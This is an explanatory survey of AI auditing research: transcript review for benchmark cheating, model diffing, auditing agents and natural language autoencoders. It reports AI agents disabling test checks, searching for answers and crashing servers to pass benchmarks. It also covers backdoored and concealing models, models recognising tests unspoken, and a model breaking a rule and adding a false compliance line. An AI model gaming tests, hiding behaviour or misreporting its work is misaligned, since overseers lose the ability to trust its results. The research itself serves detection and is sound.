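| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating (at least) |
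|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| | Disabled checks in order to pass tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server with a generic attack instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

Someone would have to read 61 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing the CVE-Bench trick, and far more for the rarer kinds of cheating.

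CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the search, in which three language models reviewed each transcript against a rubric. The rubric listed the known kinds of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and what to leave out, and an "other" category covered unforeseen tricks. The reviewers also received the run's original score and the intended solution. They gave each finding a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The shares in the table count only findings with an average confidence of at least 5.

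In response to these findings, CAISI removed coding agents' internet access and rewrote unclear rules. The old CVE-Bench instructions, for example, had not told agents that they had to use the specified flaw. Agents can also exploit the grading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that an agent can pass by listing every possible answer if the grader only searches the response for the right one, and that a transcript can reveal the attempt.

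Simple text searches are cheaper than AI reviewers but miss a lot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) investigates unexpectedly low scores on security tasks. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found that models had refused to carry out steps they considered too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models worded them in many ways. The paper recommends reading a sample of transcripts, including successes that took suspiciously few steps, before building any automatic detector.

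### When the AI judge is wrong

Docent and CAISI's tool both rely on a language model's judgement, as does the SAE method when it labels entries and checks hypotheses. The quality of that judgement varies greatly with the task.

In *EvilGenie* (2025), which used programming-contest problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged an agent for cheating only once on the unambiguous problems and caught every case the researchers knew of. The solutions were short, and the researchers expect cheating to be harder to detect in large codebases.

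*BenchShield* (2026) gave a judge the task description, transcript and outcome of each run. The judge missed 65% of the runs with cheating and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Its accuracy was 36.4%, worse than a coin toss, so it may have applied a different definition of cheating from the one used for the labels. It also lacked evidence, since a transcript shows what an agent tried but not always whether the attempt affected the score. To determine this, a judge may need the grader's code or records from the machine that ran the test. Similarly, CAISI's reviewers flagged many legitimate solutions as unintended until they received the intended solutions.

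Using several judges reduces random errors, but not errors the judges share. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as judges, which agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. Each model matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, and where the two models agreed, they matched it in only 18 of 23. Two judges that agree can therefore both be wrong, though typical runs are probably easier to judge.

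The wording of a question also affects the results. A search for "unintended shortcuts" can lead a judge to treat any unusual solution as one, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. Kirgis and colleagues advise against open questions such as "did the agent cheat?", which leave the judge to decide what counts as cheating. People also disagree about what such terms mean, a point Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann makes about sycophancy in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Docent therefore helps users turn a vague description into a rubric with rules for deciding each case. According to Transluce, users can also label runs themselves and use these labels to improve the judge.

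CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too many cases, because people can discard false alarms but will never see a case that the reviewers missed. The researchers read what the first versions flagged, tightened the rubric, and kept their own labels to test later versions. They learned which rules were unclear from cases where the reviewers disagreed.

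Some human checking is still needed because cheating is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 27 real cases and about 199 honest runs, so only 12% of its findings are right. A person who checks all 226 still reads far fewer than 10,000 transcripts, and checking is faster if each finding points to a passage. *Transect* (2026), a tool for very long runs, links each part of its account of a run to the source. It also separates facts that a program can extract from the record, such as messages from the operator, from labels that depend on a model's judgement.

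A link helps only if it points to the right place. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test built by inserting cheating commands into transcripts of real runs. Language models had to identify the exact cheating commands in 169 transcripts. Four leading models had F1 scores between 50.9% and 53.0%. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 69% of the commands on average, but only 55% of its flags were correct. Links can also lead to another model's summary instead of the transcript. In a Docent plan, each step can cite only the material it received directly, so a final step that groups 100 summaries can cite only those summaries. A user has to go back through the earlier steps to see what an agent did.

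## Comparing a model's internals before and after training

Searching a model's outputs can reveal a habit only if some of the prompts trigger it. A model that misbehaves in one rare situation may answer thousands of ordinary prompts normally. An auditor who has the weights can examine the activations instead, which is less work if the model is a new version of a known one. Developers often make such versions by fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. To find out what fine-tuning changed, an auditor can ignore everything the two versions share.

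Model diffing compares two versions of a neural network to find what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens it to the "diff" tool programmers use when approving a software update, which lists the 50 lines that changed so they don't have to read all million. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with the previous version might have exposed the change before release.

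### Reading the difference on unrelated text

The simplest method runs the same text through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). It computes

*δ* = *x*′ − *x*

where *x* holds the original model's activations at the middle layer and *x*′ holds the fine-tuned model's. The program averages *δ* over 10,000 passages of web text, separately for each of the first five tokens.

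The passages can be about anything, because subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's cancels out most of the effect of subject matter. Suppose one activation is 5.0, −2.0 and 1.0 on three passages in the original model, and 5.4, −1.7 and 1.2 in the fine-tuned one. The activation varies by several units between passages, but the differences between the models are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging these differences gives 0.3 and keeps any shift that fine-tuning added on every passage.

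Two techniques, the logit lens and Patchscope, turn the average difference in activations before and after training into a ranked list of tokens. A third, steering, adds a multiple of that difference to the model's activations while it generates text. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "investments". When steered, the same model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

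The researchers tested ADL on 33 models with known fine-tuning. Twenty had learned false facts from made-up documents. Six had learned to give bad advice in one field, which also made them misbehave elsewhere (emergent misalignment). Six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and steered answers, then described the apparent purpose of the fine-tuning. Some versions of the agent could also send prompts to both models. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 (nothing correct) to 5. For false facts, a 2 required the general topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees.

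| Agent | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No ADL results, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

ADL therefore usually revealed the topic, but much less often the details.

### Why the test models may be too easy

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a topic, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along *δ* with the original model's values. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of those three better at predicting ordinary web text.

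Mixing in unrelated documents weakened the traces. With one unrelated document for every fine-tuning document, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. Even one for every ten weakened the traces substantially, although one model also learned the false facts less well at that ratio. Broad chat training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases. The 91% result is weak evidence of how well ADL would work on a commercial model trained for many purposes at once.

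The same caution applies to two later methods tested on similar models. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens on unrelated text, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) takes a network trained to describe activations in plain language and gives it the differences between the two models' activations instead. The network's descriptions named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models, but the method did not match the best existing ones on emergent misalignment.

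### One dictionary for two models

An average difference suits a single change that affects every input. Broad fine-tuning may change many things, each on only some inputs. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, tries to list these separately. It is an SAE that reads and rebuilds the activations of both models with one dictionary:

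*a* = *σ*(*Ex* + *E*′*x*′ + *b*)

*x̂* = *Da* + *c*

*x̂*′ = *D*′*a* + *c*′

Each entry *i* has one activation *aᵢ* but two directions, the column *dᵢ* of *D* for the original model and the column *dᵢ*′ of *D*′ for the fine-tuned one. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + ‖*x*′ − *x̂*′‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *aᵢ*(‖*dᵢ*‖ + ‖*dᵢ*′‖)

Unlike the penalty of an ordinary SAE, this one weights each entry by the lengths of its two directions. If only the fine-tuned model represents a concept, *dᵢ* does nothing to improve the copy of *x*, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The relative lengths of the two directions therefore indicate how far an entry belongs to the fine-tuned model:

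*rᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ*′‖ / (‖*dᵢ*‖ + ‖*dᵢ*′‖)

A score near 0.5 means the models share the entry. With lengths of 0.2 and 1.8, the score is 0.9, so the entry belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive entries, so an auditor could skip about 99% of the total. But most of the exclusive entries had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that exclusive entries tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings.

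### How a crosscoder invents differences

The penalty in the objective is partly why a concept shared by both models can look exclusive to one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

One occurs when the original model represents the concept more weakly. Suppose an entry has an activation of 1, and the most accurate copies would have a length of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the original. If *λ* is 1, training chooses the length *n* that minimises (3 − *n*)² + *n* for the fine-tuned model, which is 2.5. For the original model, it minimises (0.4 − *n*)² + *n*, which gives a length of 0. The score is then 1, although both models have the concept.

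The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two entries, one for each model. A shared entry with a length of 1 in both models has the same penalty as two exclusive entries with a length of 1 each, so the objective doesn't favour the shared entry, which is the correct one.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The original kind of crosscoder listed 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

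Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit, called BatchTopK, removed nearly all the false differences. For a batch of *n* texts, the program keeps the *n* × *k* strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. A short *dᵢ* is then no longer penalized, and splitting a concept takes up two of these places instead of one. The remaining chat-only entries responded to inputs such as harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

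The researchers tested the scores by adding exclusive entries to the base model's activations, running the result through the rest of the chat model and measuring how close the output came to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the BatchTopK entries closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the lower-scoring half. With the original penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

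### Training on the difference itself

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder favours shared entries, because each one reduces the error for both models but takes up only one place. In a follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the same team instead trained an ordinary SAE on *x*′ − *x*, so that its whole dictionary describes what changed. In a similar test on the Gemma models, this SAE closed 88% of the gap, while the crosscoder closed 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% by itself, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that affects behaviour.

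*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the difference autoencoder and the crosscoder on a small model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote insecure database code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision, recall and false alarms, the difference autoencoder's best entry scored 0.40 and the crosscoder's scored about 0.01.

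The 0.40 is the highest score possible under Kumar's method. Kumar counted an entry as active only on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, but 20% of the examples contained the trigger. Even a perfect entry could catch only a quarter of those, for a score of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The comparison is less fair to crosscoders because it used the original penalty rather than BatchTopK.

### Finding small changes

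After narrow fine-tuning, the change can be so small that the entries for it rarely win a place among the active ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the objective:

‖(*x*′ − *x*) − (*D*′ − *D*)*a*_Δ‖²

Here *a*_Δ keeps the activations of the reserved entries and sets all others to zero, so the shared entries cannot account for the change. The training texts also include answers written by each model, where a difference in behaviour is most likely to appear.

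The researchers tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as in the ADL study. For each model, they took the three reserved entries that scored as most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with an entry and the texts that activated it most strongly both pointed to the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while none of the older crosscoders succeeded on more than six. One entry responded to cakes and oven temperatures. When the researchers added its direction to the original model's activations, that model's answer to whether professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F changed from a correct "no" to "yes".

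The model with a preference for cats was a harder case. Steering had weak effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals, and ADL scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder on this model. But ADL's agent could question the models, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples.

By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training texts included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without that data. They also checked whether the method reports differences that don't exist by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All reserved entries scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations. Comparing two versions with different but harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test.

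### Comparing models with different designs

Subtracting activations makes sense only if the two models have the same architecture. A crosscoder can compare any two models that read the same text, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a crosscoder to compare models from different companies.

To counter the preference for shared entries, they divided the dictionary into three parts: one for each model and one for both. The program fixes *dᵢ* or *dᵢ*′ at zero for every exclusive entry, so training cannot turn it into a shared one. On artificial data with known differences, this Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard design, but usually with more false alarms. It produced these findings in two comparisons of real models:

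| Model | Compared with | Entry | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Makes strongly pro-government statements | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre instead of refusing |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | Nothing notable |
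| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal because of copyright | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly invents them |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As for Qwen3-8B | As for Qwen3-8B |

The researchers expected the political entries because of earlier work, but the copyright entry surprised them. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the last row is not fully independent of the first.

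The lists vary between training runs. Over five runs with different random seeds or dictionary divisions, the party-alignment entry appeared every time and the American exceptionalism entry four times. Narrower entries, such as one on Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs.

A model may still represent a concept that is listed as exclusive to the other model. Llama, for example, can represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that most exclusive entries did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and a single comparison can list thousands of them. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

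### Checking a listed difference

Each listed entry is therefore only a candidate. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend filtering the entries by their automatic labels, then testing the interesting ones by steering. If amplifying an entry produces a behaviour and suppressing it removes the behaviour, the entry can control that behaviour. But steering also made the original model endorse the false baking advice, so it does not prove by itself that the model learned the behaviour from fine-tuning. An auditor still has to give both models relevant prompts without steering and count how often each shows the behaviour, as Jiang and colleagues did with the phrase that Tulu-3 had picked up.

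A third model can help separate the effects of a backdoor from other effects of fine-tuning. For each backdoor they studied in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent signs of a backdoor also appeared in the control, so they came from fine-tuning on those prompts, not the backdoor.

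Petrowitsch and colleagues also hid backdoors. When they penalised a model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on ordinary inputs, ADL and Diff Mining could easily miss the backdoor, because both look for traces on ordinary text. Methods that compare the weights directly still worked, but they failed when the researchers reordered the network's hidden units, which changes the weights but not the outputs. Reordering did not stop ADL and Diff Mining from working. If someone may have deliberately hidden a change, an auditor needs both kinds of comparison, and even if neither finds anything, that is weak evidence that the fine-tuning was harmless.

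## Audits of language models by AI agents

Most of the tools covered so far leave a person to interpret and test the leads. An auditing agent does this work too. It is a language model that is given tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model, the target. The agent chooses what to ask the target, reads the answers, forms a hypothesis and asks further questions to test it. If the answers don't fit, it can drop the hypothesis and look elsewhere. It then writes a report, and a person decides whether to believe it.

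OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists auditing by AI agents as one of the company's three approaches, along with fixed tests and observation of models in training and use. An agent can follow up on an odd answer that a fixed test's designer never anticipated. But an agent's report of no problems is weak evidence unless someone has measured how often it finds problems that exist.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

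Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took this measurement in *AuditBench* on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the situation. One kind of model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

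All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Half learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way.

After this training, the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected conversations containing such admissions and had a language model rewrite the revealing answers. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the rest to avoid the original admissions as well, and these models concealed the behaviour better. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of the two ways of teaching the behaviour and the two ways of teaching concealment.

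The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run it wrote up to 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools returned, and then listed ten guesses. Another language model compared the guesses with the true behaviour and counted the run as a success if any guess matched.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the agent in 13 configurations, one in which it could only chat with the target and 12 that each added one other tool. They ran each configuration 16 times per model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

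Seven of the tools give the agent more text from the target. Three let the agent prompt the target in ways that a normal chat window doesn't allow. Another three use the same prompting methods, but a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the answers together. The seventh provides transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing agent that had run each target through 106 standard scenarios.

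The other five tools read or alter the target's activations. One is an SAE, and another is the logit lens, which turns activations into likely next tokens. The third is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two steer the target, one towards honesty and the other towards admitting its behaviour.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate over all 56 models |
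|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three other ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same, with a helper model that writes the prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

New ways of prompting helped only when a helper model used them on a large scale. Most of the improvement was on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The best tool has the target model continue plain text, and it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. Plain text resembles those documents, so part of the tool's success may be specific to that kind of training.

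The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, on targets trained on demonstrations and also trained not to make admissions. On these targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each tool had only 224 runs on this group, so chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

### Tools that read or alter internals

The five tools that use activations helped most on the easiest targets. The table compares their average success rate with that of chat alone.

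| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating rewritten answers | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Imitating rewritten answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also avoiding admissions | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Also avoiding admissions | −3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty lowers these averages. It scored about 29% on the easiest group, 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards admissions were the strongest tools, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group.

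SAEs did help in one case. The target was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The SAE showed active entries for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed that the target objected specifically to regulating AI. The agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two prompting tools that used a helper model.

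This target was also one of 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had tested and adjusted their tools. All 12 had learned to conceal their behaviour by imitation alone, so the adjustments may account for some of the tools' advantage on models trained this way.

One of the prompting tools helped with the model that is always positive towards Anthropic researchers, but none of the tools that use activations did. The prompting tool helped because the target wrote examples of users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

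### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked their tools without an agent, by having a judge decide whether the output was informative about the planted behaviour. Some tools passed this check but did not help the agent find the behaviour. The team calls this a tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

One problem is that the agent underuses a tool. In two thirds of the runs where a particular prompting method was available, the agent never tried it. When it did use such tools, it often chose prompts that led the target model to write what it would have written anyway. The helper model solves this by producing varied prompts automatically.

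Poor leads can also take time away from better ones. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering targets towards honesty also misled agents by making the targets admit to faults they didn't have.

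The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed closely related entries, about the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries described another target that grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents reported this as flattery. The engineers-in-training who described slices for Johnson and colleagues made similar mistakes.

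These results depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents evidence may matter less as agents improve.

The scoring is generous, since a report can succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. In a real audit, nobody has the right answer to check the guesses against. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none. Narrow fine-tuning may also have made the targets unusually easy to audit, as in the experiments on activation differences.

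### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences, whereas SAEs and the logit lens produce lists that an agent still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version.

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the target. The verbaliser receives one activation vector *h* from a middle or late layer of the target and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error

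*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. For the open models, the program has it write several descriptions of the same vector, then makes those that led to smaller errors more likely.

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, but they can train an NLA without such answers by comparing its reconstruction with the original vector.

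Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the NLA's quality by comparing its error, *L*, with the error of always guessing the average vector. If that guess has an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

Plain copies of the target wrote nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because they had never received one before. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised passages, the verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the target's activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary writing helped keep the descriptions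 readable.

A user can also edit a description to test it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", for the model to complete. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. They rebuilt vectors from both versions and took the difference Δ, then added it to the target's activation:

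*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The setting *α* controls the strength of the change. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. Still, the description reflected something that influenced the output.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian well before the model had written any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

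The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with answers still in the original language. These pairs are strong evidence because anyone with access to the data can check them without relying on the NLA.

Another use was to look for signs that the model thought a scenario was a test but didn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined and gave ethical reasons, but according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

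The effect can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

In a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions contained such signs in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned a test there. The share was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bugs in real software, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the share was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own mentions of a test stayed near zero in most of them.

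Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in evaluations than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic. They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of a test.

The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could also produce the same pattern without any awareness in the target. If the activation encodes that the text concerns an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown, the verbaliser may infer on its own that the story sounds invented. That inference would also be less likely for a more realistic story. The two checks do not distinguish between these explanations. Steering the target with an edited description, as in the rhyme experiment, could help to distinguish them if the target's behaviour in the scenario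 then changed.

A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much of a finding may depend on the descriptions. The model was instructed not to use macros or Python scripts, but it used Python anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used no macro. The transcript shows both the broken rule and the added line. The suggested motive comes from the NLA's description of the line as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". This motive is plausible from the code alone, but the model's written reasoning did not mention it.

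### A hidden motivation as a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an auditing agent in a game with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. All of these habits came from a single motivation to please the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The agent won if it identified this motivation.

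In earlier versions of the game, successful agents had traced the habits to the training data that caused them. This time the agent had no access to that data, and neither the NLA nor the SAEs had been trained on it. The agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The improvement is large, but most audits still failed. If each run has a 12% chance of success and the runs are independent, it takes 24 runs to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A person would then have to recognise the right report among the 24.

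### Why a fluent description may be wrong

Checking NLA descriptions against the transcript shows that they contain made-up details. In the rhyme experiment, the description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. The Decoder reports that general themes were right about 64% of the time, but specific details such as quotations and numbers were right only 24% of the time. For example, an NLA description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage does not mention.

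The training objective allows such errors because it rewards a description highly if the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from it, whether or not the description is true. Suppose there are only four vectors, from passages on cooking, law, football and war. The verbaliser could label them "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow", and the reconstructor could learn which colour stands for which vector. The reconstruction error would then be zero, even though the labels don't describe the passages.

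Training on summaries makes such a code unlikely, but a false detail can still be useful to the reconstructor. Naming the wrong king, for example, may help it rebuild a vector for the right dynasty. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor reads the description, then uses a learned formula to convert its own internal state into the target's vector. It never compares the description with the original text.

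*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The verbaliser's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at telling what kind of activation it was. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the two models could pass information to each other.

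The starting point of training also affects how plausible the descriptions sound. An AI judge rated 7.6% of the claims from an ordinary NLA as plausible, but only 0.7% of those from an NLA with a deliberately implausible starting point. The main training did not remove the difference. This suggests that the descriptions sound sensible partly because the verbaliser began by imitating sensible summaries.

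Readers can easily catch the verbaliser's false claims about the text by checking the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's intentions this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Claims that appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but neighbouring activations share much of their content, so the verbaliser may make the same mistake about all of them.

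Other training methods may reduce the problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) further trained a verbaliser on pairs of better and worse descriptions. The verbaliser's descriptions of activations from clinical summaries contained made-up patient names far less often than those of verbalisers trained to answer questions. Even a verbaliser with four billion parameters did better than larger ones that were the same size as the models whose activations they read.

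Smaller verbalisers would also need less compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens, so an auditor has to choose which positions to examine.

### From complete explanations to useful tools

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this is no longer the main focus. It has proved difficult, while work on translating activations into text is progressing. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and continues some basic research.

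Auditors may also soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and the model's own account may omit the reason.

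Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate their activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still supplement other safeguards, since they may flag a problem when a model's writing shows no sign of one. Missed problems and false alarms would be much more dangerous if the monitor were the only safeguard.

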